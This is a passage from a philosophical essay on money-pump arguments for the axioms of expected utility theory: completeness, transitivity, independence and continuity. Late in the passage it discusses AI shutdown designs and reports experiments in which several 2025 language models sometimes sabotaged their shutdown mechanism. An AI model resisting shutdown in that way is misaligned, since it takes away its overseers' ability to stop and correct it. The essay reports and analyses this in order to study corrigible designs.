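At point 4 the agent might take B-, because it doesn't prefer the egg to B-. If it refuses at point 3, it therefore risks ending up with B- and can't get anything it prefers to the album (B), so a cautious agent takes the album there. At point 2 it is then choosing between A-- and the album, and might take either. If it refuses at point 1, it therefore risks ending up with A-- and can't get anything it prefers to A-. So it accepts A- at point 1, paying a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free. Gustafsson calls this the Precaution Money Pump, and it is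 forcing.

The obvious objection is that if taking B- at point 4 would be foolish, the agent can decline it. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will later follow a suitable tie-breaking rule. He replies that this certainty doesn't affect his argument, which assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. The objection would succeed if breaking the rule were irrational, but that would contradict decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still reachable are relevant to a choice.

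This argument therefore depends heavily on separability, and it also needs other principles, such as the one in step 5. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley answers these pumps with a policy of never choosing an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg will therefore refuse A- and take the album, but if nobody has offered it the full egg, it might swap the album for A-. Its choices depend on its history, but it never chooses an option when it would prefer another available one.

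Thornley's proof of this last claim assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what it will be offered, and can reason by backward induction. Suppose the agent could take A at point 1 but goes on to point 2, where it must choose between B and C.

The agent foresaw the choice at point 2, so it can't prefer A to both B and C, or it would have taken A. Suppose the policy makes it act against a preference at point 2. Then the policy must rule out one option, say B, because the agent prefers A to B, and leave only C, even though the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C, which contradicts the fact that it can't prefer A to both. The same reasoning extends to trees with more outcomes.

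Gustafsson would say that the egg is a sunk cost by point 2. He discusses a similar idea, forward induction, in which the agent assumes that its past choices were rational and works out what it must do now for them to have been so. He objects that nobody has explained why it should matter at point 2 whether an earlier choice was rational, when the agent can no longer change it.

This complaint is reasonable against anyone who says that rationality requires the policy, but weaker against an agent that simply follows it. The agent has no preference between the album and A-, so it has to settle the choice somehow, and consulting its own history does not make it worse off by its own preferences. That may be enough to support a forecast of how the agent will behave.

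The assumption that the agent knows what is coming is more restrictive. An agent that gives up the egg without knowing what comes next may find that it prefers the egg to every available option, in which case the policy, read literally, forbids them all.

### A rule for whole plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a more general rule that ranks whole plans and can handle chance events. Petersen builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, in which Bradley (2015) argues that agents with incomplete preferences don't need fully transitive ones.

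Bradley's example is a teacher who can place each student's marks only within a range.

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as level. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher doesn't rank them. Transitivity would require the teacher to put Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks a reasonable teacher could decline to do so.

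The dollar test makes the example less convincing. Adding a mark to both ends of Bob's English range would still leave each student better at one subject, so the supposed tie between Bob and Carol behaves like a gap. If it is a gap, the teacher's ranking is incomplete but transitive. Petersen's theorems about avoiding losses are unaffected, because Bradley's weaker condition also holds for every agent with transitive preferences.

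The condition is Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It says that no chain of "at least as preferred as" may end in a strict preference for the last item over the first:

$$\text{if } X_1 \succsim X_2,\; X_2 \succsim X_3,\; \dots,\; X_{n-1} \succsim X_n, \text{ then not } X_n \succ X_1.$$

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates Suzumura consistency. An agent satisfies this condition exactly when filling in its preference gaps could produce a complete, transitive ranking that keeps its existing preferences and ties. If the agent has no gaps, Suzumura consistency is the same as transitivity.

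Bradley also proposes a choice rule called Strong Maximality. The agent crosses out every option to which it prefers some other available option. It then crosses out any option it regards as exactly as good as one already crossed out, and repeats this step until it can cross out nothing more. Suppose it prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a preference gap between A and C. A more familiar rule, Maximality, would let it choose A or C, since it prefers nothing to either. Strong Maximality would let it choose only A. Bradley proves that, when there are finitely many options, Strong Maximality always leaves at least one to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

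Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds a tie-breaker that looks back to the start of the tree. Let $S_n$ be the plans still available at point $n$ that survive Strong Maximality there, and let $S_1$ be the plans that survived it at the start. Then the agent may follow plan $p$ at point $n$ exactly when

$$p \in S_n, \text{ and there is no } q \in S_n \text{ such that } q \in S_1 \text{ but } p \notin S_1.$$

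The agent follows a plan that is acceptable now and, where possible, one that was also acceptable at the start.

In the single-souring tree, $S_1$ contains the plans that lead to the egg or the album. At point 2 the album and A- both survive Strong Maximality, but only the album was acceptable at the start, so the agent takes it. In the Precaution Money Pump the egg and the album are again the only outcomes acceptable at the start. If the agent reaches point 4, it keeps the egg, so it has no reason to pay at point 1. If none of the outcomes acceptable at the start is still available, the tie-breaker has no effect and the agent can still choose. This avoids the problem with a literal reading of Thornley's policy.

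Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it, and invulnerable if it is both. The main results for Suzumura-consistent agents are as follows.

| How the agent chooses | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopically, with Strong Maximality | No chance events | Unexploitable |
| Naively, with Petersen's rule | No chance events | Reaches only outcomes acceptable at the start |
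| Naively, with Petersen's rule | Chance events with plan-independent probabilities | Follows only plans acceptable at the start |
| By backward induction, with Strong Maximality alone | No chance events | May fail to be opportunistic |
| By backward induction, with Petersen's rule | No chance events | Reaches an outcome acceptable at the start |
| By backward induction, with Petersen's rule | Any chance events | Follows only plans acceptable at the start |

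Gustafsson's forcing pump works only on an agent that looks ahead and distrusts its own later choices, so it doesn't contradict the top row. A myopic agent holding the egg would refuse to pay a dollar to keep it.

Probabilities are plan-independent if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it, as in a lottery draw. The chance of getting a loan may depend on the agent's plans, because a lender who is good at judging character is more likely to lend to someone who plans to repay. A naive chooser looks forward from wherever it is, so it may decide not to repay once it has the money, even though that plan would have made the loan less likely. Petersen notes that this limitation also applies to naive agents with complete preferences. The result for agents that use backward induction with the rule doesn't require plan-independence, but both results for chance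 events assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed.

Backward induction gives no answer when the agent can't rank the options at a later point, so it needs an extra step. Rabinowicz had suggested that the agent take each possible later choice in turn, find the best solution assuming it will make that choice, and then compare the solutions. Petersen proves that combining this method with Strong Maximality alone isn't enough. An option that was unacceptable among all the options at the start may be acceptable at a late point, when few options remain. Backward induction can miss this because it compares only the options at each point, and looking back to the start corrects the problem.

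These results seem to settle that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies if it follows the right rule for choosing. They don't refute Gustafsson's claim about rationality, because the rule violates decision-tree separability. There is a separate dispute, about trammelling, over whether an agent that follows such a rule ends up acting as if it had no gaps.

### Paying to avoid an option

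Allowing gaps also weakens the case for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. One reader who discussed Thornley's essay tried to pump this agent by offering it A or C, hoping it would take C, and then charging it a penny to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A. The agent would end up with A, but two pennies poorer than if it had taken A at the start.

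An agent that foresees the upgrades avoids this. It knows that if it chose C, it would accept both upgrades and end up with A minus two pennies, so it takes A straight away.

The reader then changed the example so that A costs a penny at the start.

| What the agent can choose | What it does |
|---|---|
| A for free, or C with no upgrades | Sometimes takes A, sometimes C |
| A for a penny, or C with two upgrades at a penny each | Always takes A for a penny |

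Only what follows C has improved, yet the agent now pays a penny to avoid C. Thornley agrees that this looks odd and is inclined to call it irrational. But the agent hasn't followed a dominated strategy, because it ends with A minus a penny and doesn't prefer any other outcome in the tree to that.

The gap protects the agent. If the agent were indifferent between A and C, then taking a penny off A would normally make it prefer C. It would then prefer A minus a penny to B, B to C, and C to A minus a penny, which is a cycle that the upfront pump can exploit. With a gap, taking the penny off A need not make the agent prefer C. Gustafsson's method of using small charges to turn ties into preferences therefore requires completeness.

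The reader concluded that paying to avoid extra options is close enough to being dominated that transitivity is worth keeping, which seems reasonable. Thornley has also become less sure that forecasts should assume agents know in advance what trades they will be offered. An agent that doesn't know might take C and then pay for both upgrades. So there may be a practical case for expecting capable agents to have transitive preferences, even if there isn't an equally good one for expecting complete preferences.

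### Imprecise beliefs and gambles

Gaps can come from an agent's beliefs as well as its values. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if a new company survives its first year, and the evidence supports any probability of survival between 30% and 60%. The ticket's expected value is between £3 and £6. If the agent prefers one option to another only when it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, the agent has a gap between the ticket and £4 in cash, and still has one if the cash is raised to £4.10.

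Petersen relies on a theorem of Bradley's that covers both values and beliefs. Under certain technical conditions, it represents an agent with incomplete preferences as a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a function measuring how desirable things are. The agent prefers one prospect to another when all the pairs rank the first higher. On this view, an agent can reasonably leave two options unranked when it has little evidence, and more intelligence won't change that unless it also produces better evidence.

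A critic can accept the range of probabilities but reject the demand for unanimity, arguing that perhaps the agent should lean towards the ticket because it is worth more than £4 across two-thirds of the range. This argument assumes that equal stretches of the range deserve equal weight, and an agent willing to assign such weights is close to having a single probability.

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble over gambles with known probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between the egg and the album.

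| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | egg | album |
| Flipped gamble | album and $1 | egg and $1 |

However the coin lands, the agent won't prefer the flipped gamble's outcome to the plain gamble's. Under a principle called Statewise Maximality, the agent may therefore rationally have no preference between the gambles. But Stochastic Dominance, which compares only the chances of each outcome, requires the agent to prefer the flipped gamble, because it offers the same chances of slightly better outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance.

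They first attack the main opposing argument, that the agent needn't prefer the flipped gamble now because it already knows it wouldn't prefer that gamble's outcome once it saw the coin. Their counterexample is a pair of gambles that both give an egg, one with an extra dollar on heads and the other with an extra dollar on tails. The agent knows it won't be indifferent between the outcomes once the coin has landed, but it should plainly be indifferent between the gambles now. So knowing that one will later have an attitude isn't always a reason to have it already.

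Their positive argument adds a third outcome, a cup of poison, which is worse than both the egg and the album in every way the agent cares about. If a fair coin decides between the egg and the poison, it surely doesn't matter which one goes with heads, and the same is true of the album and the poison. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
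|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | egg | album | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | album | egg |
| Gamble 3 | album | poison | egg |
| Gamble 4 | album | egg | poison |

Each row swaps the poison with one other outcome in the row above, so the agent should be indifferent between neighbouring rows. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison in state 3, so that state can be ignored, and the gambles otherwise differ only in that the egg and the album are swapped. The agent should therefore also be indifferent to swapping the egg and the album in the plain gamble. The flipped gamble makes that swap and adds a dollar to both results, so the agent should prefer it.

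Francis and Gustafsson recognize that the assumption about poison is close to what they want to prove. They reply that it applies only when the agent can compare the outcomes, and that rejecting it would mean giving up this kind of reasoning almost everywhere. This reply seems good enough. An agent represented by a set of utility functions also agrees with Stochastic Dominance, because every function in the set gives the flipped gamble a higher expected utility.

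However, Harvey Lederman proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance says that an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Francis and Gustafsson would reject this principle, and give the example of a job with two possible pay packages. One is $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. On average the gamble offers $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday linearly should prefer the fixed package. Yet they might be unable to rank it against either of the gamble's outcomes. An expected utility maximizer avoids the conflict because its preferences satisfy both independence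 and Negative Dominance.

### Would a capable agent keep its gaps?

Bales suspects that the pump against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour. One reason to agree is that a forecaster doesn't need a forcing pump. An agent that sometimes gives up the egg and sometimes accepts A- will occasionally lose a dollar for nothing, and designers who penalize waste will tend to remove this behaviour. But they could do so by giving the agent Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule, which would leave its preferences incomplete.

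An agent's choices can give evidence of gaps in its preferences, which addresses a second doubt, that no one could detect such gaps from behaviour. Suppose an agent choosing among an egg, an egg with a dollar and an album sometimes takes the egg with a dollar and sometimes the album, but never the plain egg. This fits a model with complete preferences if the agent is indifferent between the two things it takes. If it is then offered the egg with a dollar, the album or the album with a dollar, that model predicts it will always take the album with a dollar. An agent with a gap may still take the egg with a dollar, and if it does, a model that includes the gap better predicts its choices across both sets of options.

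Other critics argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build an equally powerful agent with complete ones, and that the complete agent would often be simpler because it would need no rule for handling gaps. For choices among sure outcomes, the first claim nearly follows from Suzumura consistency, which guarantees that some complete ranking is compatible with the agent's preferences. An agent that maximized that ranking would never choose an outcome if the original agent preferred another available one.

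That gives a designer who only wants a powerful agent a reason to leave the gaps out, but other designers may want them. Thornley proposes giving an AI system preference gaps between outcomes that differ in when people shut it down, in the hope that it will not give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that safety requires incomplete preferences. A complete agent of equal power would not suit these designers, because filling the gaps would give it preferences about when it is shut down.

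## Does avoiding sure loss force an agent to treat risk as expected utility theory says?

An agent could rank every pair of options without cycles and still break the axioms that deal with risk. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of one of these axioms, independence. In a simplified version of his example, an agent prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, because the odds are almost the same and the prize is much bigger. But it prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, because it doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing.

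As in the earlier $3 million example, one pair of gambles is the other pair with a chance of winning nothing (here 89%) mixed into both gambles, so independence rules out the combination of preferences.

### Paying to swap, and paying to swap back

Suppose a draw has an 11% chance of coming up green. The agent holds a safe ticket, which pays $1 million if the draw is green. A trader offers to swap it for a risky ticket, which gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million if the draw is green, and charges a dollar for the swap. The agent prefers the risky ticket, so it pays. If the draw comes up green, the trader offers to swap the tickets back for another dollar. The agent now prefers a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, so it pays again.

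| What happens | Chance | Keeps the safe ticket | Makes every swap offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not green | 89% | $0 | −$1 |
| Green, and the risky ticket would have won | 10% | $1,000,000 | $999,998 |
| Green, and the risky ticket would have lost | 1% | $1,000,000 | $999,998 |

The agent is worse off in every row. But this pump only works on an agent that doesn't look ahead. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would make the second swap and end up paying more for the safe ticket, so it declines to buy the risky one.

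A pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* catches the sophisticated agent by starting it off with the risky ticket.

```
[1] --- pay a dollar and keep the risky ticket, with no later offer
 |
 +--- refuse: (2) --- 89%: nothing
               |
               +--- 11%: [3] --- swap for $1M
                          |
                          +--- keep the 10/11 chance of $5M
```

At point 3 the agent would take the million, so refusing at point 1 gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. It would rather pay a dollar for a 10% chance of $5 million, so it pays. If it had refused both offers, it would have held the same ticket and been a dollar better off however the draw came out. At each point the recommended choice ends the dealings, so the argument needs only the weaker assumption about backward induction that supports the upfront pump against circular preferences.

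The agent has paid to remove an option from its future. People do this too, and it can be sensible if they expect to be tempted. The agent might add that it could not have refused both offers, since it couldn't make its later self refuse. Gustafsson answers a similar defence of circular preferences by agreeing that the payment is rational given the preferences. He objects instead to the preferences, which are the only reason the agent can't carry out the better plan.

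The decision theorist Peter Wakker used the same structure in 1988 to argue that such agents will refuse free information. Suppose the draw has taken place, the agent doesn't know the result, and it must now pick one of the two tickets. Someone offers to tell it the result first. If the result is green, the agent will take the safe ticket, and otherwise both tickets are worthless. Accepting the offer therefore gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. It would rather have the 10% chance of $5 million that it can get by choosing without knowing the result, so it turns the offer down.

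Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that this depends on a single draw deciding the outcome of both tickets. If each ticket had its own draw, the agent might well want to hear the results, because it could then choose a ticket that could still win. David Kelsey, in the same commentaries, doubts that refusing information is always irrational. Someone might decline a cancer test because a positive result would make medical insurance unobtainable, or decline a genetic test because they don't want to live for years knowing they will die young. In the first case, as Kelsey notes, the information takes away options, and in the second it seems to make life worse in itself. Neither reason applies to the agent with the tickets.

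### How far the pump reaches

Allais's own example differs slightly from the simplified one.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. The two gambles in each pair differ only in the first two columns, and in the same way. These preferences don't determine what the person would want after learning that the result lies in those columns. If they would prefer the certain million, the pump above works. If they would prefer the 10/11 chance of $5 million, a mirror image of that pump works on gambles 1 and 2. If they would be indifferent, neither pump works.

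Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, covers all three cases at once by adding a coin toss. On heads the agent gets gamble 2 and may pay two cents to swap it for gamble 1, and on tails it gets gamble 3 and may pay two cents to swap it for gamble 4. It would accept either swap. But before the toss, accepting both swaps gives the same chances as refusing both: 50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing. The agent would therefore pay two cents without improving its chances. *Money-Pump Arguments* completes the pump by having the trader offer, before the toss, to withdraw both offers for one cent. The agent would rather lose one cent than two, so it pays.

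This argument assumes that a gamble becomes worse if its prizes get slightly worse and their chances stay the same, which even a very cautious agent can accept. It also works against a different pattern of preferences, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because in each case they know the odds of the bet they choose. If a coin decides which pair of bets they face, they have a 50% chance of winning whatever colour is drawn, whether they follow these preferences or go against them.

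Expected utility theory needs a slightly stronger version of independence than these pumps establish. They don't rule out an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between a chance of A and the same chance of B. Gustafsson replaces A with a slightly worse version, A-, which the agent still prefers to B. A chance of A- is worse than the same chance of A, so by transitivity the agent prefers the chance of B to the chance of A-, and the first kind of pump applies. The argument also needs completeness to rule out a preferential gap between the chance of A and the chance of B.

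### Do risks already run still count?

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Peter Hammond derives independence without relying on a trader. He starts from the idea that "acts are valued by their consequences" (quoted by Levi) and turns it into two conditions on behaviour in decision trees. First, at any point in a tree, the agent behaves as it would if the tree began there. Second, the results it chooses depend only on which results are available, not on the shape of the tree.

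Two decision trees offer the same two prospects, an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. In the first tree, the agent picks a ticket before the draw. In the second, the draw comes first, and the agent picks a ticket only if the result is green. One condition requires the agent to behave after green as if its decision began there. An agent with the Allais preferences then takes the million, which gives it the 11% chance overall. The other condition requires it to choose the 11% chance in the first tree too, but there it chooses the 10% chance of $5 million. So its behaviour can't satisfy both conditions. Hammond shows that any behaviour that satisfies them reveals an ordering of prospects that obeys independence.

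The argument depends mainly on the condition about starting afresh, which closely resembles Gustafsson's decision-tree separability. This condition is also stronger than the slogan about consequences, since someone could care only about consequences and still think a plan should be evaluated by the whole spread of consequences it might have had.

Machina (1989) takes roughly this position in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. An agent that violates independence cares about how the parts of a gamble combine, so it would be odd for the agent to discard some of them halfway through. After green comes up, it should still count the 89% risk of nothing that it has just survived. It then compares the same two whole gambles as before the draw and gets the same answer, so it keeps the risky ticket and never pays anything.

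A familiar example makes this more appealing. A mother has one sweet and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. One child wins the toss. The other points out that the mother still has the sweet and that, by her own account, tossing a coin is better than handing it over. She refuses to toss again, and few people would call her inconsistent.

But the mother may just care about fairness. Giving a child the sweet after a fair toss is then a different outcome from giving it without one, and once the outcomes include that difference, she doesn't violate independence. Irving LaValle suggests in the 1989 commentaries that most temptations to violate independence come from leaving out something like this, such as the regret of having turned down a certain million. Wakker sympathizes, but warns in his reply that outcomes described so fully may become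 intractable, a point he credits to a lecture by Machina. It is also hard to see what the Allais agent would add to its outcomes, unless it really dreads losing a million that was within its grasp. Without that dread, the 89% risk is over, and Gustafsson would call it irrelevant.

LaValle mentions another drawback of violating independence that seems important for forecasts. An expected utility maximizer can replace everything beyond some point in a decision tree with a single number. An agent that violates independence can't safely do this, because what lies beyond that point may interact with the rest of the tree. LaValle concludes that such an agent might need to set out its views on everything it cares about in "the future of the universe" before it could trust its ranking of today's options. Designers may want independence for this reason even if nobody tries to money-pump their system.

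(Resolute choosers also avoid the pump by giving weight to the past, as do agents that follow updateless decision theories, which choose a whole policy as if they had not yet learned anything.)

### Buchak's alternative

In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2013) explains in detail how a rational agent might have the Allais preferences. She declines to call the preferences irrational or to redescribe the outcomes to remove the conflict with expected utility theory. Instead, she replaces that theory with risk-weighted expected utility theory, in which the agent has utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk, which a function $r$ represents.

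To apply the theory, list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities $u_1$ to $u_n$, and let $P_i$ be the probability of doing at least as well as $u_i$. The gamble's value is

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

The agent starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome, its guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function $r$ of its probability. If $r(P) = P$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(P) = P^2$, uncertain improvements count for less than they do in expected utility, so the agent is cautious. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, Allais's gambles have the following values.

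| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, $r(P)=P^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $1M for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 2: 10% $5M, 89% $1M, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 |
| 3: 11% $1M | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| 4: 10% $5M | 0.2 | 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 |

Expected utility favours the chance of $5 million in both pairs. The risk-weighted values match the preferences Allais described.

They also make the agent exploitable. Once it knows that the 11% event has occurred, it values a 10/11 chance of $5 million at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, which is more than the certain million. So let it start with gamble 1. The trader announces that if the 11% event occurs, he will offer to swap the million for the 10/11 chance, unless the agent pays him a dollar now. The agent knows it would accept the swap, so refusing to pay leaves it in effect with gamble 2. It values that at 0.9901, and would give up almost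 a hundredth of the utility of a million to avoid it. It pays the dollar to keep a million it already had. (No choice of the form $r(P) = P^k$ gives the simplified preferences, because $r(0.10)/r(0.11)$ then always equals $r(10/11)$. Other functions do.)

In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise a different problem, to which Buchak (2017) responded in *Replies to Commentators*. Winning a million dollars is never a sure outcome, because the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a crash. Expected utility theory can ignore these later risks by averaging over them. Buchak's theory can't, because grouping outcomes changes how risky a gamble is. For instance, equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 have a risk-weighted value of 5/9, but first replacing the two lower outcomes with their risk-weighted average reduces the value to 4/9.

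Thoma and Weisberg therefore spread each prize into a bell curve of utilities, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the utility of the million. Gamble 1 is now worth about 0.887 and gamble 2 about 0.900, so the agent takes the riskier gamble in both pairs, as an expected utility maximizer would. Halving the spread and making $r$ slightly more cautious restores the Allais preferences, but only if the agent is almost completely certain that bad luck will never take away as much utility as the million provides. An agent with $r(P) = P^2$ is already very cautious, because it turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. These results seem to be a serious problem for the claim that the theory makes sense of ordinary people's choices, though they don't show that a cautious agent of this kind is impossible.

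The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's fifth postulate and suggests that theorists stop trying to justify it and ask what happens without it. The comparison works well for rankings of gambles, where Buchak's theory is consistent and satisfies stochastic dominance. It works less well for choices over time, where an agent with the Allais preferences must either let past risks or plans affect its choices, or sometimes pay for what it could have had for free.

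### A penny to avoid any risk at all

*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends Buchak's theory to infinite weights and shows that an agent can then put the worst possible outcome ahead of every other consideration while still satisfying stochastic dominance. Such an agent would refuse any gamble whose worst outcome is worse than the alternative's, however unlikely that outcome is. Its preferences violate continuity as well as independence.

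Bales describes what a trader could do to an agent that violates continuity. Let A be the agent's life as it is, B something slightly less good, and C a disaster. The agent prefers A to B, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, even one with a tiny chance of C. If it prefers A to B by some margin, there is an A-, say A minus a penny, that it prefers to B. By transitivity, it prefers A- to every gamble between A and C. So it will pay a penny to escape any risk of C, whether 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

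An expected utility maximizer eventually stops paying. It gives up the penny to remove a risk of size $\varepsilon$ only if

$$u(A) - u(A^-) < \varepsilon\,[u(A) - u(C)].$$

If C is a billion times as bad as losing a penny, the agent stops paying once the risk falls below one in a billion. To keep paying forever, it would have to assign C a utility of minus infinity.

In the reverse case, the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of something wonderful. Gustafsson thinks both cases come arbitrarily close to exploitation, since the trader collects a fixed payment for almost nothing. He proposes a principle that forbids such trades, but concedes that it may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could have had for free. If the agent answers that C is infinitely bad, Gustafsson replies that it should then pay any finite amount for the tiniest reduction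 in the risk of C, which looks fanatical.

Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation" rather than exploitation, because the agent doesn't face a guaranteed loss. This seems right. In the one case in a thousand where C would have happened, paying the penny leaves the agent far better off, so the strategy of paying isn't dominated. Someone may still find the preference crazy, but they will need a reason other than avoidable loss.

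Bales also doubts that such an agent is easy to exploit. Suppose a system designed to promote wellbeing treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A stranger asks it for £100 and promises something of infinite value in return. The system has to consider whether the stranger is lying, and whether another use of the £100 would do more to secure infinite value. Usually another use will. But by the same reasoning, if every £100 could slightly reduce the chance of an infinite disaster, the system will never spend £100 on anything else.

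Theorists can model agents without assuming continuity. Bales cites work by Hausner, Wendel and Fishburn that drops it, and a result by McCarthy and colleagues that drops completeness too. The standard approach replaces the single utility with a list of utilities in order of priority. The agent compares two gambles by their expected value on the first item, and turns to the second only if they tie on the first. Such an agent can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, so the money pumps used to argue for those axioms don't work on it. Bales cautions that models with so few constraints may not predict much. He also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that an argument from exploitation supports it. LaValle found independence compelling but thought continuity much more dubious whenever outcomes have an ethical side.

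### Absolute priorities for artificial agents

Some writers want artificial agents to violate continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for this using the example of shutdown instructions. "Non-Archimedean" means that some values are so large that no number of smaller ones can add up to them. One motivation is experiments in which several leading language models of 2025 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism after being warned that they would be shut down before finishing a series of tasks.

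Suppose designers add a bonus to a robot's utility whenever it obeys instructions about shutting down. The bonus works if it is larger than anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. But the gains grow with the number of tasks, so enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. With an infinite bonus, an obedient robot's total utility would be infinite whether it did its task well or badly, so it would have no reason to work well. A list of priorities avoids both problems, because the robot compares its options first on obedience and then, among the obedient ones, on how well they accomplish the task.

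The title is too strong, since for a robot with a known limit on what it can gain, a large enough finite bonus produces the same choices as strict priority. The paper also acknowledges that strict priority works badly under uncertainty. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to drive to get coffee. The paper argues that shutdown is easier, because the instruction is clear and people can design the surrounding systems to cope when the robot stops. Its model also assumes the robot can choose whether to obey. A real robot could only make obedience more or less likely, and strict priority would then require it to devote all its resources to tiny improvements in the odds. The paper leaves open how to build such a system.

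Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends absolute constraints more generally and tries to deal with small risks. One argument is that if a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely that something has gone wrong with its goals than that its designers really would want this, so a firm prohibition should improve its behaviour. Barrington prefers a prohibition to giving the system a false belief, such as that humans are uniquely valuable, because a capable reasoner may discover that the belief is false or draw strange conclusions from it.

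In Barrington's model, the agent first compares acts by how seriously each can be expected to violate its duties, using rounded figures. A trip to the supermarket has such a small chance of killing someone that its figure rounds to zero, so the agent may go if the trip is worthwhile. Barrington rounds the expected violation, not the probability, so a tiny chance of killing a billion people still counts.

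The rounding has a drawback. In one example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie would have a duty not to pull the trigger if he knew the chamber was loaded, and no reason to frighten Amber by pulling it if he knew the chamber was empty. But he doesn't know, and a 1% risk counts as zero, so the many lives at stake give him enough reason that he should pull. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. It also means that Ronnie would refuse a free look at the chamber, and would pay a penny to avoid being told whether it was loaded.

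Barrington replies that money pumps show only that an agent brings about a worse outcome than it could have, and an absolutist doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone. This reply works better for Ronnie than it would for the Allais agent. To save the penny, Ronnie would have to learn what was in the chamber and then pull the trigger even if it was loaded. The outcome would be the same except for the penny, but if the chamber was loaded, he would have killed Amber knowingly, which his duty forbids.

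Barrington also denies that training will gradually remove such constraints. Designers could punish a system for taking forbidden risks even when they turn out well, as when it prescribes a headache pill that had a 50% chance of killing the patient and the patient recovers. Or they could train a separate module to veto the plans of a reward-maximizing module. In either case, the system would not get more reward by breaking the constraint. If designers can specify the forbidden risks well enough, this answers the claim that training must push a system towards maximizing expected utility.

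An agent forbidden to kill someone outright could still get around this by dividing the act into a thousand steps, each with a risk of death small enough to round to zero. Barrington suggests that the agent round more finely once it has taken some of the risk. Its choices would then depend on risks it has already run, as those of Machina's agent do.

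## Which of these arguments survive if an agent can bind itself to a plan?

Most of the pumps described so far work because the agent can't rely on its later self. The agent with circular preferences pays to keep A because it foresees swapping A for something else, and the agent with the Allais preferences pays to remove an option that it expects to take. Neither would need to pay if it could settle its later choices in advance.

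An agent might bind itself to a plan by resolve, treating the fact that it adopted the plan as a reason to carry it out. Or something else might fix the later choice, such as a contract, a lock or a change to the program that will make the choice. Philosophers have mostly argued about resolve, but the second kind of binding may matter more for machines.

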